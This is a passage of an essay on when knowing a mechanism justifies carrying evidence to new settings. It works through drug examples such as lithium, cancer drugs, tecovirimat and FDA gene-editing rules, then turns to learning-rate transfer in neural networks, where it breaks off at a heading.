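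Some patients do very well on lithium and others hardly respond, and a mechanism might explain why. In a small 2015 study, Jerome Mertens and colleagues reported that nerve cells grown from bipolar patients' cells were overactive, and that lithium reduced the overactivity only in cells from patients who had responded to the drug. A test based on this finding would be useful even if the enzyme lithium acts on remained unknown.

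Doctors do know a good deal about how the body gets rid of lithium. The kidneys handle it much as they handle sodium, and they retain both when sodium is scarce. A low-salt diet or certain blood pressure drugs can therefore make a safe dose poisonous. In 1949 several Americans whose doctors had told them to avoid sodium died after using lithium chloride in place of table salt. A doctor who knows this mechanism can identify patients who differ dangerously from those in the trials, even without a theory of mania. This fits Pérez-González and Iranzo's view that mechanisms are most useful for blocking a transfer.

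### Aspirin and other drugs that came before their explanations

Bayer began selling aspirin for pain and fever in 1899. People relied on it for some seventy years because it worked in people like themselves, before the British pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that it stops the body making prostaglandins, chemicals involved in both pain and fever. Researchers then traced this effect to an enzyme called cyclooxygenase. The enzyme also helps platelets, the cell fragments that start blood clots, to clump together, which strengthened the case for using aspirin against heart attacks, but that use still needed trials. In ISIS-2, a trial of 17,187 patients with a suspected heart attack, a month of aspirin cut deaths from heart and blood vessel disease by about a fifth. Aspirin disables the same enzyme in everyone, but in ASPREE, a 2018 trial of 19,114 mostly healthy older people, it did not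 clearly reduce such disease and caused more serious bleeding.

In *Useful Fictions or Distorting Frames?*, Shaywitz (2026) gives two further examples, metformin and clozapine. Researchers have proposed that metformin, a diabetes drug, works by acting on an enzyme called AMPK, on the cell's energy supply or on gut bacteria, but they have not agreed on one explanation. Clozapine is the only drug approved specifically for treatment-resistant schizophrenia. It binds to at least five families of receptor, and researchers still debate its mechanism after more than 50 years. It may work through several modest effects at once, in which case a search for a single target would fail.

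These drugs are good evidence that a treatment shouldn't be refused just because nobody can explain it, but much weaker evidence that an unexplained effect can be trusted in an untested setting. Doctors trust lithium for mania because investigators tested it against a placebo in people with mania, so the study setting and the target setting were nearly the same. Doctors still have to extrapolate from patients who join trials to those who don't, but they can often watch for the effect in the individual patient and, with lithium, measure the drug's level in the blood.

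The familiar examples don't show how often drugs with unknown mechanisms succeed, because most of those that failed have been forgotten. Trials in patients justify using lithium, but investigators can't always run a trial in the patients concerned, as with the treatments covered by one of the US rules discussed in the next section.

### Cancer drugs that did not need their targets

A drug's accepted mechanism can also be wrong. Many modern cancer drugs are supposed to work by blocking one protein that tumour cells need. This can be tested in cells that lack the protein. If the mechanism is right, these cells should already be dying, and the drug should not kill any that can live without the protein.

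Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2019), in *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs*, tested whether ten cancer drugs work through the six proteins they were meant to target. Earlier studies had reported that cancer cells need five of these proteins. The sixth, caspase-3, helps cells kill themselves, and one of the drugs was supposed to switch it on. The team used CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to remove the proteins from cancer cells. The cells grew normally without the first five, and every drug killed cells that lacked its target as effectively as cells that still had it. According to Fierce Biotech's *Many cancer drugs targets are misidentified, study finds*, investigators had already used these drugs in at least 29 clinical trials with more than 1,000 patients.

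The older evidence came from two kinds of experiment. In one, researchers reduced the proteins by RNA interference, which blocks a gene's messenger RNA, and the cells stopped growing. In the other, they added drugs that bind the proteins, and the cells died. Such agreement is reassuring under robustness analysis, but two unrelated errors could have produced it. RNA interference can accidentally affect other genes, a drug can bind other proteins, and almost any serious disruption in a cell will stop it growing.

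Lin and colleagues then looked for the real target of one of the drugs, OTS964, which its developers had aimed at a protein called PBK. They exposed bowel cancer cells to a lethal concentration of the drug and collected the few survivors. *On-target toxicity limits the efficacy of CDK11 inhibition* (Julian, Crozier and colleagues, 2025) reports that every resistant line had a mutation in a different protein, CDK11. Putting the mutation into cells not previously exposed to the drug made them resistant too. This is much better evidence that CDK11 is the target than showing that the drug binds it in a test tube, because changing the proposed target changed the drug's effect.

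Finding the right target did not produce a useful treatment. In a preprint, Julian and colleagues describe a more suitable CDK11 blocker, which they tested in mice engineered to let them distinguish the harm from blocking CDK11 from any other harm. Blocking CDK11 was itself widely toxic, apparently because healthy tissue also needs the protein, and this left little room between a helpful dose and a dangerous one.

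In the 2019 experiments, the group chose drugs for which nobody had reported a resistance mutation in the target, so ten failures out of ten don't show how often cancer drugs in general have the wrong target. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers also cautioned that the long-established cell lines they used may behave differently from tumours, and that another protein might take over when the target is missing.

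If a drug still kills cancer cells that lack its supposed target, it must kill those cells by some other route. The cells' survival without the target is a weaker reason to reject it. *Cellular Fitness Phenotypes of Cancer Target Genes from Oncobiology to Cancer Therapeutics* reports that many cell lines survive the loss of proteins targeted by approved, effective drugs. Some of those drugs work partly by attracting immune cells, which a dish of cancer cells doesn't contain.

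An accepted mechanism that nobody has tested in this way should count as a hypothesis, however many papers repeat it. A mistaken mechanism can be especially damaging when a treatment is moved to a new setting. If a company had enrolled only patients with PBK-rich tumours, it would have selected them by a feature irrelevant to how OTS964 kills cells. If the drug had then failed, the company might have blamed the tumours and looked for others with even more PBK. A company that admitted it did not know the mechanism would at least have had reason to test a range of tumours and compare the results.

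### Whether mechanisms help researchers find drugs

People use statistics about drug development to support three separate claims: that knowing a mechanism helps researchers find drugs, that it helps them predict which drugs will succeed in patients, and that it helps them predict which effects will carry over from animals to people. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't necessarily support the others.

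Researchers usually compare two ways of searching for drugs. In target-based screening, they choose a protein and look for substances that act on it, as Endo did when he searched fungi for something that blocked HMG-CoA reductase. In phenotypic screening, they look for substances that produce a desired change in cells or animals and leave the mechanism for later.

*How were new medicines discovered?* (Swinney and Anthony, 2011) traced the origins of 259 drugs that US regulators approved between 1999 and 2008. Seventy-five were first-in-class, meaning they worked in a way no earlier drug had, and 50 of these were small molecules rather than biological products such as antibodies. Phenotypic screening produced 28 of the 50, and target-based screening produced 17. Among follower drugs, which reuse a known mechanism, target-based screening produced 83 and phenotypic screening 30. This reversal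 makes sense because an existing drug has already shown which protein is worth targeting.

A later count by Eder and colleagues produced very different results. They traced 78 of the 113 first-in-class drugs approved between 1999 and 2013 to target-based work and only 8 to phenotypic screening, according to *Complementary Approaches to Existing Target Based Drug Discovery*. They covered a longer period, and 33 of the 78 were biological products. They also put 25 drugs in a separate "chemocentric" group, for searches that began with a compound already known to have some effect. The counts therefore depend heavily on how researchers classify the drugs.

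Neither count includes failed projects. If phenotypic screening's 28 drugs came from 1,000 projects and target-based screening's 17 came from 300, the target-based projects succeeded twice as often. Swinney and Anthony point out that the industry was concentrating on targets in those years, which would mean that phenotypic screening produced more drugs from fewer projects. But the approved drugs had taken 20 years or more to develop, so work on many of them began before that shift. The counts show that researchers can find new drugs without starting from a mechanism, but not how likely either method is to succeed.

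### Whether they help predict which drugs will succeed

The best figure for prediction comes from Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*. They listed 29,476 pairings of a drug's target with a disease, drawn from development programmes added to a commercial database since 2000. A pairing had genetic support if variants in the gene for that target were linked to the same disease or a very similar one in people. This was true of 2,166 pairings, or 7.3%. They then divided the success rate with support by the success rate without it:

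relative success = (successes with support ÷ attempts with support) ÷ (successes without support ÷ attempts without support)

The ratio was 2.6 from the first human trials to the market. It was 3.7 for genes that cause rare inherited diseases, where researchers can usually be surer which gene is responsible.

Drugs with genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it, but most still fail. If about 10% of all clinical programmes end in approval and 7% have genetic support, the success rates are roughly 23% with support and 9% without. Finding a genetic link is also only an early step towards a drug. In type 2 diabetes, large studies of common variants had implicated 862 genes, of which 7 were the targets of marketed drugs. Four of those 7 were also among the 19 genes behind rare inherited forms of the disease.

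Most of the genetic evidence emerged after the drug programmes had started. One advantage of this timing is that developers could not have put more money or effort into a drug because of evidence they didn't yet have. But such figures don't show how much success rates would rise if companies used genetics to choose their targets from the start, as *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* says of earlier estimates of this kind.

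Genetic support is evidence about cause, and it comes from humans, so it doesn't have to be extrapolated from mice. Parents pass on one of their two copies of each gene by chance, a little like random assignment in a trial. If people who inherit a less active version of a gene get a disease less often, and ancestry does not explain the link, the gene probably affects the disease. For example, common variants in the gene for HMG-CoA reductase, the enzyme that statins block, change cholesterol only slightly, but they point to a protein on which a drug can have a large effect.

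The steps between the gene and the disease may remain unknown. A genetic variant acts from conception, while a drug may be given after decades of damage. The drug can also affect other proteins, and the gene provides no evidence about those effects. Minikel and colleagues could not account for direction, so they counted a drug that blocks a protein as supported even when the genetic evidence suggested boosting it. Such mismatches may make the advantage of genetic support look smaller than it is. Genetic support is evidence about one part of a mechanism, and it can be useful even when the rest is unknown.

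### Whether they help predict transfer from animals

Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, collected 122 systematic reviews covering 367 therapies for 54 diseases. Of the 281 therapies first tested in animals at least ten years earlier, half had reached some kind of human study, 40% had reached a randomised trial and 5% had been approved.

The 5% figure depends a good deal on which diseases the reviewers studied. Of the 281 therapies, 166 were for diseases of the heart and circulation, including stroke, and about 1% of those were approved. Roughly 10% of the others were approved, calculating from the rounded figures. The rate for cancer was 20%, but that was only 3 of 15 therapies. Reviews about translation may also be more common in fields where something has already succeeded, which would raise the rates.

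The paper became better known for its claim of 86% "concordance" between positive animal and human results. For each of 62 therapies, the researchers divided the share of human studies with positive results by the share of animal studies with positive results, and then averaged the ratios. The 86% is therefore not the share of therapies for which animal studies gave the right answer. Suppose drug A succeeds in 8 of 10 animal studies and 4 of 10 human ones, and drug B in 4 of 10 animal studies and 8 of 10 human ones. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their geometric mean, the usual average for ratios, is 1. That would be perfect concordance, even though the animal studies favored the wrong drug.

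The share of positive results also falls as the human studies get stricter, from 62% of all clinical studies to 50% of randomised trials. In animal studies it was 79%. Ineichen and colleagues suspect that weak designs inflated the results of both the animal studies and the early human ones. If so, some of the agreement between them comes from bias in both. Few studies compare animal and human results one therapy at a time. *Animal to human translation*, a review of earlier figures, describes one that covered six treatments and found that the animal and human results agreed for half of them.

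Newer work has not changed the overall conclusion much. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, published in September 2026, followed 1,257 studies of treatments for sudden injuries in small rodents. About 20% led to human trials. Of 83 drugs from that group whose later history was clear, 3 (3.6%) were new drugs approved for the condition tested, 4 were qualified successes, and 29 had approval for other conditions. The 3.6% is not comparable with Ineichen's 5%, because all 83 drugs had already reached human trials.

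In *The 5% Problem*, Sueur (2026) reviewed 86 works that cite Ineichen's paper. Sueur favours methods that avoid animals, but concedes that a therapy can miss approval for lack of money or because it is hard to manufacture, so the 5% does not measure the failure of animal studies alone. He describes the 5% as a share of therapies that had succeeded in animals, but the original count covered therapies tested in animals. He also argues that poor experiments can't be the main problem because more rigorous animal studies find smaller effects, but this doesn't follow. If the true effect in rats is small, a careful study that finds a small effect is a better basis for predicting results in people than a careless one that finds a large effect.

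These studies show that success in animals is an unreliable guide to approval, which is a reason to want further evidence of some kind. But none of them sorted therapies by whether anyone knew the mechanism, so they can't show whether that knowledge improves transfer. The genetic figures can't show this either, because they compare drugs already in human trials and use evidence from humans. Minikel and colleagues found that metabolic disease drugs with genetic support were 1.38 times as likely to move from laboratory and animal work into human trials, but companies decide which drugs enter trials, so entry doesn't show that an effect has transferred.

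A direct test would take therapies that had worked in animals and record, before any human trial, whether researchers had confirmed the mechanism in the animals and checked the relevant stages in human tissue. It would then compare how therapies with and without this evidence fared in the trials. The comparison would have to allow for the quality of the animal studies, since laboratories that check mechanisms may also be more likely to randomise their animals. Researchers have little incentive to do such work. Shaywitz reports the view of Jack Scannell, an analyst of drug research, that academics gain few prestigious papers from checking whether an animal model responds to drugs as patients do, and that if a company paid for the work, its competitors would soon use the results.

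## Two US drug rules that ask for a mechanism

The FDA usually approves a drug because trials in patients show that it works. The company doesn't have to explain how, so drugs such as lithium can reach the market without an agreed mechanism. Under two policies, the FDA does ask for evidence of a mechanism, and both are for when nobody can run the usual trial. The Animal Rule, in force since 2002, covers drugs against dangers such as nerve gas and smallpox, because testing them would mean poisoning or infecting people on purpose. The Plausible Mechanism Framework, which the agency proposed in 2026, covers genetic treatments for diseases so rare that a product may suit only a handful of people.

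### What the Animal Rule requires

According to the FDA's *Animal Rule Approvals*, the rule is for products against serious or life-threatening conditions caused by exposure to lethal or permanently disabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear substances. The rule applies only when human trials of effectiveness would be unethical and field trials, which would study people after an accident or attack, aren't feasible. The FDA's *Animal Rule Summary* excludes products that could win approval under the agency's other standards, so a company can't choose this route just to save money. The company must also test the product's safety in people, usually healthy volunteers.

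The FDA's *Animal Rule Information* sets out when animal studies can take the place of human trials of effectiveness. All four of these conditions must hold:

1. Investigators understand reasonably well how the substance causes harm and how the product prevents or substantially reduces it.
2. The product works in more than one species that investigators expect to respond as people would. One species is enough if it is a sufficiently well-characterised model for predicting the human response.
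3. The outcome in the animal studies is clearly related to the benefit wanted in people, generally survival or the prevention of serious illness.
4. Data on how the product moves through the body and acts there, or other relevant data, allow investigators to choose an effective human dose.

A company needs evidence of mechanism to understand the harm and how the drug prevents it. It usually needs such evidence to choose a dose too, because a small animal may clear a drug from its blood several times faster than a person, so the same dose per kilogram could be far too high or too low. The condition about outcomes instead stops a company from relying on a change in some intermediate measurement when the aim is to keep people alive, which is the mistake doctors made with heart-rhythm drugs.

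Only the demand for more than one species relies on repetition, and investigators also need a reason to expect each species to predict the human response. With compactin, for example, they would have needed grounds for using dogs and leaving out rats. They can use a single species if they know it well enough. They would still have to explain the mechanism even if the drug succeeded in ten species. The rule is close to Williamson's position, which also doesn't require investigators to know every detail of the mechanism.

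The animal results only have to make a benefit in people "reasonably likely", so the company must also study the product in patients if an emergency ever makes that feasible and ethical.

### Tecovirimat's approval for smallpox

Smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it. The World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980, but some governments store drugs in case someone releases the virus. One is tecovirimat, sold as Tpoxx.

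Tecovirimat acts on VP37, a protein that the smallpox virus and its close relatives use to wrap new virus particles in an outer membrane. Without this membrane, the virus can multiply inside a cell but has trouble getting out and infecting other cells. Because the target belongs to the virus, it is the same in a monkey or a person. However, the infected body still affects how much of the drug reaches the virus and how the disease develops.

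Monkeys become severely ill from the smallpox virus only after very large doses, so researchers used two related viruses, injecting macaques with monkeypox virus and rabbits with rabbitpox virus. The US label for tecovirimat describes three main studies in macaques. All 16 macaques on placebo died, while 15 of the 17 that started the drug on the fourth day after infection survived. Three of the six that started on the sixth day survived. In the main rabbit comparison, nine of ten treated animals survived and all ten on placebo died.

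The researchers then had to choose a dose for people. In 2018 Douglas Grosenbach and colleagues reported that rabbits needed 40 mg per kilogram a day and macaques only 10 mg, but that the effective dose produced higher blood levels in the macaques. The researchers based the human dose on the macaques' levels, because aiming for the rabbits' lower levels might have left people with too little of the drug. They chose 600 mg twice a day, which gave people higher blood levels than those that had protected the macaques. In a trial of 449 volunteers, most of whom took this dose, they found no worrying pattern of side effects. The FDA approved the drug in July 2018.

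This was a strong case by the standards of the Animal Rule. The drug had a known target that all the viruses shared, and it had prevented deaths in two species. But relying on it for smallpox meant assuming it would also work against a different virus in a different host.

### Two trials in people with mpox

Monkeypox virus also infects people, causing the disease now called mpox. When it spread around the world in 2022, doctors used tecovirimat. *Tecovirimat for Clade I MPXV Infection in the Democratic Republic of Congo* (PALM007 Writing Group, 2025) says their evidence came from animals and from safety tests in healthy people. The outbreak let investigators test the drug in people infected with the same virus species as the macaques.

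The PALM007 trial took place in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where clade I, the deadlier of the virus's two main branches, was spreading. CIDRAP's *Mpox drug Tpoxx didn't speed lesion healing in clade 1 patients* describes the participants as hospitalised adults and children, who took tecovirimat or a placebo for 14 days. The tecovirimat group had 295 patients and the placebo group had 302. The medical reference service epocrates gives the median time for skin lesions to clear as 7 days with the drug and 8 without. The hazard ratio, which here compares how quickly the two groups recovered, was 1.13 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.31). A value above 1 favours the drug, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

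The STOMP trial tested tecovirimat against clade II mpox in seven countries. CIDRAP's *Tpoxx doesn't improve on placebo in achieving key mpox outcomes* reports that investigators randomly assigned 275 adults to the drug and 137 to a placebo. Offit's *Does Tecovirimat Treat Mpox?* reports that an estimated 83% recovered on tecovirimat and 84% on placebo. *Tecovirimat for the Treatment of Mpox*, by Zucker, Fisher and colleagues (2026), gives a hazard ratio of 0.98 (0.74 to 1.31). The drug did not noticeably reduce severe pain or clear viral DNA faster.

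Pooling the two trials, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a hazard ratio of about 1.10 (0.96 to 1.25). This estimate is rough because the trials defined recovery differently and studied different clades. It is consistent with a small benefit but makes a large effect on recovery time unlikely in patients like these.

### Why tecovirimat may have disappointed

The patients were much less ill than the animals. Every untreated macaque died, but only 1.7% of the patients in PALM007 did. *Tecovirimat No Aid for Time to Lesion Resolution With Mpox* (Solomon, 2024) reports that STOMP enrolled people with mild to moderate mpox and a low risk of severe disease. A drug that slows the spread of a virus may save an animal that would otherwise die, yet do little for a patient whose immune system is already controlling the infection.

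Neither trial could properly test whether tecovirimat prevents deaths, as it did in animals. In PALM007, about 10 of the 597 patients died, or 1.7%. If the drug had halved the risk, there might have been seven deaths on placebo and three on tecovirimat, a difference that could easily arise by chance. In a disease with a 30% death rate, halving the risk in groups of the same size would have meant about 90 deaths on placebo and 45 on the drug.

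Mild disease doesn't fully explain the STOMP result. A drug that stops the virus from spreading might be expected to clear viral DNA sooner even in patients who would have recovered anyway, but tecovirimat did not do so in STOMP. Tests can detect leftover DNA in a healing lesion after the virus has stopped spreading, so this is not decisive evidence against the mechanism. *Tecovirimat Is Safe but Ineffective* (2025) gives another reason for caution. Some STOMP participants took the drug openly, without a placebo group, and they had fewer lesions than the PALM007 patients but recovered more slowly. Timothy Wilkin, an infectious disease specialist, said researchers still did not know what controls how mpox progresses and clears.

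Late treatment is another possible explanation. The macaques did worse when treatment began on the sixth day after infection, and most people don't notice symptoms until about a week after infection or later. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the result of PALM007 was the same whether patients began treatment within seven days of their lesions appearing or later. That counts against delay as the explanation, although even the earlier group may have started too late. Days since infection are also hard to compare between macaques and people, because a large injection of virus causes disease much faster than an ordinary infection does.

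The dose may have been too low for some patients. Tecovirimat is absorbed best with a fatty meal, which a sick person may not be able to eat. 2 Minute Medicine's *Smallpox therapy tecovirimat not efficacious in treating clade II mpox* notes that STOMP did not test higher doses. Or the drug may protect people less well than it protects macaques, for a reason nobody has found.

These explanations came after the results, as the alteplase explanation for nerinetide did, so they need new evidence. If the disease was too mild for a benefit to show, tecovirimat should help people with severe mpox, including some with weak immune systems. STOMP did not compare immunosuppressed patients with a placebo group, so it didn't test this prediction in them.

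The trials should lower confidence that the drug works against smallpox, but by how much depends on how likely a useful drug was to fail in mild mpox. Suppose someone had thought there was a 70% chance that tecovirimat would substantially reduce smallpox deaths. Suppose also that disappointing mpox trials had a 40% chance of occurring if the drug works against smallpox and a 90% chance if it does not. The new estimate would be

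0.7 × 0.4 ÷ (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.28 ÷ 0.55, or about 51%.

If mild disease would have hidden the benefit 80% of the time, the estimate would fall only to about 67%. The mpox trials can't show which figure is closer to the truth. Using tecovirimat in a smallpox outbreak could be reasonable at either estimate, because smallpox is deadly and side effects in both trials were about as common on placebo as on the drug.

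When the FDA (2002) issued the Animal Rule, it kept the option of considering human data alongside the animal studies. There is now a good deal of human data on tecovirimat, but it comes from patients with mpox, and the FDA approved the drug for smallpox.

### KJ and the Plausible Mechanism Framework

KJ Muldoon was born in August 2024 with severe CPS1 deficiency. His liver lacked a working enzyme that helps turn ammonia, a waste product of protein, into urea. Without it, ammonia builds up in the blood and can damage the brain or kill. In February 2025 doctors in Philadelphia gave him the first of three infusions of a treatment made only for him. Tiny fat particles carried the instructions for a base editor, an enzyme that changes single letters of DNA, into his liver cells. They also carried a guide RNA, a short molecule that leads the editor to a matching stretch of DNA.

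Over the seven weeks after the first infusion, KJ was able to eat more protein, and his doctors halved his dose of a medicine that removes excess nitrogen. An ordinary randomised trial was impossible because the product matched his particular mutation.

In November 2025, Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, who then led the FDA and its centre for biological products respectively, proposed a new route to approval, using KJ as their example. On 23 February 2026, the FDA released a draft, *Considerations for the Use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), that turned the proposal into advice for sponsors, the companies or institutions that develop treatments.

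A sponsor must identify a genetic, cellular or molecular fault with a clear connection to the disease, and the treatment must act on that fault or close to it. KJ had a mutation called Q335X, which cuts the enzyme short. The sponsor must then confirm that the treatment reached its target. Fierce Biotech's *FDA illuminates new approval pathway for bespoke gene editing therapies* reports that KJ's team had edited 42% of liver cells in mice. His doctors did not take a liver sample from him, so nobody knows how many of his own cells the treatment corrected.

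Finally, patients must get better, and the sponsor must show that the treatment caused the improvement. KJ's results are encouraging because severe CPS1 deficiency isn't expected to improve on its own, but they come from one child over a short period. His doctors also knew he had been treated when they adjusted his diet and medicine, and an infant's need for protein changes with growth, so the treatment may not explain all of the improvement.

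A sponsor must still meet the usual legal standard for approval, which is substantial evidence of effectiveness and enough information to conclude that the product is safe. The FDA expects that one adequate, well-controlled study could provide the evidence of effectiveness if other findings support it, such as proof that the treatment reached its target or a link between the dose and the patient's response. Evidence about the mechanism can therefore support the clinical result but can't replace it. In this respect the framework requires more than the Animal Rule, which allows approval before the product has helped any patient.

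### Judging improvement without a placebo group

With so few patients, the study often has no placebo group. Investigators instead compare patients with their own earlier condition and with the disease's natural history, the course it takes in untreated people. The FDA recommends observing patients before treatment begins. Investigators may need little more than general knowledge of the disease to attribute a rapid and dramatic improvement to the treatment, but they will probably need detailed records of untreated patients to show that a treatment slows a gradual decline.

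Makary and Prasad wrote that the data must be strong enough to exclude regression to the mean, according to the Oligonucleotide Therapeutics Society's *FDA's Plausible Mechanism Pathway for Personalized Therapies* (2026). Suppose a child averages two medical crises a month but joins a study after a month with five. The next month will probably be better even if the treatment does nothing.

Historical records can also mislead when care has improved. The death rate in PALM007 was 1.7%, compared with 4.6% reported for mpox in the country in 2023, perhaps because patients in the trial received hospital care or were healthier to begin with. If investigators had given everyone tecovirimat, with no placebo group, and seen the same death rate, a comparison with the 2023 figure would have wrongly suggested that the drug cut deaths by more than 60%.

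A known mechanism, such as tecovirimat's action on a known target, can make it easier to believe that a treatment caused an improvement, but it doesn't correct a faulty comparison.

### From one mutation to another

The framework could also help extend gene-editing treatments to patients whose mutations nobody has treated before. Different mutations in one gene can cause the same disease, and an editing treatment can often be adapted to another mutation by changing only its guide RNA. Under the FDA draft, a sponsor could put several versions of a treatment into one application if they all correct the gene in the same way, for example by restoring its normal sequence. After approval, strong evidence for the mechanism could help justify adding a version for a mutation that was not in the trial. The sponsor would have to show in laboratory cells that the new version edits its target, and check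 whether it also edits DNA elsewhere. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said that a disease with 100 mutations in one gene would no longer need 100 clinical trials.

Counting successes would give weak support for adding a new version. Suppose five patients with five different mutations all improve. A treatment that worked in only 55% of patients would produce this result about one time in twenty, since 0.55^5 is about 0.05. The stronger argument is that all the versions use the same editor and delivery method and produce the same normal gene.

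This resembles Steel's comparative process tracing. The editing benefits the patient only through the corrected gene, so if two versions correct the same gene in the same proportion of liver cells, the later steps should be much alike, whichever mutation each patient began with. Investigators can also test the editing in cells before treating anyone, which gives them some of the evidence Endo's group lacked when it wanted to predict compactin's effect in people.

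A guide RNA might still lead the editor to the wrong stretch of DNA and cause harm that doesn't involve the corrected gene, which is why the FDA wants a separate check for each version. Patients may also differ after the bottleneck. Restoring an enzyme in a healthy infant could prevent brain damage, while restoring it in an older child might come too late. Small studies also provide little evidence about rare harms. If none of ten patients has a serious side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 26%, because at that rate about one in twenty groups of ten patients would have no cases.

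On 27 October 2026 the FDA issued a second draft with more detail on adding new versions to an approved product. Akin's *FDA Focuses On Individualized Gene Therapy Development* (2026) explains that a sponsor would define an "individualized feature space", the limits within which the editing components may vary. In most cases, the sponsor could then add a new version within those limits using laboratory data alone. But the FDA would expect clinical data where the link between laboratory results and patients' outcomes is not well understood and predictable.

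That condition still requires repetition, because investigators must compare laboratory and clinical results for several versions of a treatment to learn how much editing in a dish is enough to help a patient. Knowing the mechanism reduces the number of patients they need, but it doesn't replace this comparison.

### Objections and current status

Patient groups have objected most to the requirement for a well-characterised natural history. Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework May Exclude Patients It Aims To Help* reports their complaint that the phrase is vague and could shut out treatments for many rare diseases. The law firm Arnold & Porter also expects many diseases to remain outside the framework until researchers know more about their course (*FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development*, 2026). Because the rarest diseases have the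 fewest records, the framework may be hardest to use for the patients who are also least likely to get a trial.

The objection is serious, but relaxing the requirement would make it harder to tell whether a treatment worked or the patient improved temporarily, as can happen without treatment. The International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology (ISPE, 2026) instead asked the FDA to tighten the requirement by specifying "contemporary" natural history data, which would reduce the problem of comparing today's patients with people who received older care.

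Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer official, told BioSpace that the February draft added little to the 2025 article and did not mention cancer, though she thought its approach could apply there (*FDA's Bespoke Pathway To Focus on Gene Editing and RNA-Based Treatments*). The word "plausible" also understates what the framework requires. The theory behind the heart-rhythm drugs was plausible, but the drugs killed people. Under the FDA's framework, a sponsor must show that the mutation causes the disease and that patients improve.

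Neither draft is binding. Comments on the February draft were due by 27 April 2026. The FDA still marked it as a draft in June, and there is no sign that the agency has finalised it since. Comments on the October draft are due by 27 November. Makary and Prasad have left their posts, but BioSpace's *New FDA draft guidance doubles down on expediting approvals* treats the October draft as a continuation of their policy. The Legal 500's *FDA Signals A "Fit-for-Purpose" Era For Rare Disease Developers* (2026) reports that industry leaders at a rare disease meeting in the same week as the October draft wanted proof that the promised flexibility would lead to action.

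### What the mechanism has to make up for

Both policies ask for a mechanism because the usual trial in the target population is unavailable, but the missing evidence differs. Under the Animal Rule, investigators can run and repeat large controlled experiments in animals but not in people with the disease, so the mechanism has to support the inference from animals to people. Under the Plausible Mechanism Framework, investigators can treat the right people but have too few of them for an ordinary trial. The mechanism helps them judge whether the treatment caused an improvement, and later whether a version for another mutation will work.

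The second task is usually easier, because two versions of an editing treatment may differ only in their guide RNA, while a macaque injected with a large dose of monkeypox virus differs from a person with smallpox in many ways that could matter. Knowing tecovirimat's target was not enough to predict its effect in people with mpox, even though the macaques had been given the same virus.

Doctors will also discover a wrong prediction sooner with a gene-editing treatment than with tecovirimat. They can follow each patient who receives a new version of the treatment, and the FDA can require sponsors to keep collecting safety data after approval. An official told Fierce Biotech that the agency could withdraw a product that proved less safe or effective than expected. A direct test of tecovirimat against smallpox would have to wait for an outbreak.

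## Learning rates: carrying a setting from small to large neural networks by theory

Developers find a good learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, by training a network several times at different rates and comparing the losses. This is often too expensive for a large network, though not for a small one, and the best rate for a small network is usually wrong for a large one. Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, is a set of rules for converting the small network's best rate into one for the large network. The rules come from a theory of how wide networks learn, so developers who use them are relying on an account of a mechanism as well as on past successes. Later experiments suggest that this account is partly wrong, although the rules often work.

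### Why the best rate changes

A neural network is made of layers of units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the total. Most of the network's parameters are weights. A network's width is the number of units in a layer, and its depth is the number of layers.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, trained simple image classifiers with widths from 256 to 8,192. With the usual settings, the best learning rate shifted about tenfold over that range. The widest network performed very badly or failed to train when it used the narrowest network's best rate. The team found a similar problem in transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

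### Deriving the rule

Suppose a unit receives the inputs x₁ to xₙ through the weights w₁ to wₙ. Its total is

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A training step changes each weight by a small amount Δwᵢ. For the same inputs, the total then changes by

Δs = Δw₁x₁ + Δw₂x₂ + … + Δwₙxₙ

Training gives all the terms in this sum the same sign. The gradient for each weight is its input xᵢ multiplied by an error signal that is the same for all the unit's weights. The direction of the step in wᵢ reverses with the sign of xᵢ, so Δwᵢ × xᵢ has the same sign for every i. The sum therefore grows in proportion to n, whereas terms with random signs would mostly cancel.

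The size of each Δwᵢ depends on the optimiser. Adam, the basis of the optimiser most often used for language models, divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size. Each weight therefore moves by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of its gradient. If the inputs are typically about 1 in size, the total changes by about n × η. To keep that change the same at every width, developers must make η proportional to 1/n.

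In a network of width 256 with a learning rate of 0.001, one step changes each unit's total by about 256 × 0.001 = 0.256. At width 4,096, the same rate would change it by about 4.1, which is far too much if the total itself is around 1. The wide network has 16 times as many units per layer, so the developer divides the rate by 16, to 0.0000625. One step then changes the total by about 4,096 × 0.0000625 = 0.256, the same as in the small network.

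The starting weights need a different rule because developers choose them at random. Random terms mostly cancel, so their sum grows only as √n, and it is enough to make the spread (standard deviation) of the starting weights proportional to 1/√n. The output layer is an exception. Training pushes the units that feed it in the direction of the output weights, so those terms stop cancelling and their sum grows as n. Its starting weights therefore have to shrink as 1/n. In the input layer, each unit receives a fixed number of inputs however wide the network is, so nothing needs to change. Going from width 256 to 4,096 with Adam, the rules are:

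| Weights | Spread of starting weights | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hidden layers (those in between) | divide by 4 | divide by 16 |
| Output layer | divide by 16 | divide by 16 |

Lowering a single learning rate for the whole network would stop the hidden layers from changing too fast, but the input layer, which turns words into numbers, would then hardly learn.

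The rule depends on the optimiser. With plain gradient descent, the hidden layers keep the same rate at every width, because under these settings their gradients already shrink as 1/n. A developer who knew only that dividing by the width had worked with Adam would set the wrong rate here. Yang and colleagues also use the theory to suggest why Google's T5 language models could share one set of settings from 220 million to 11 billion parameters, while GPT-3's developers had to lower the rate as their models grew. GPT-3 used Adam, whereas T5 used Adafactor, which makes each step proportional to the size of the weights and so automatically makes part of the correction for width.

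### The original tests

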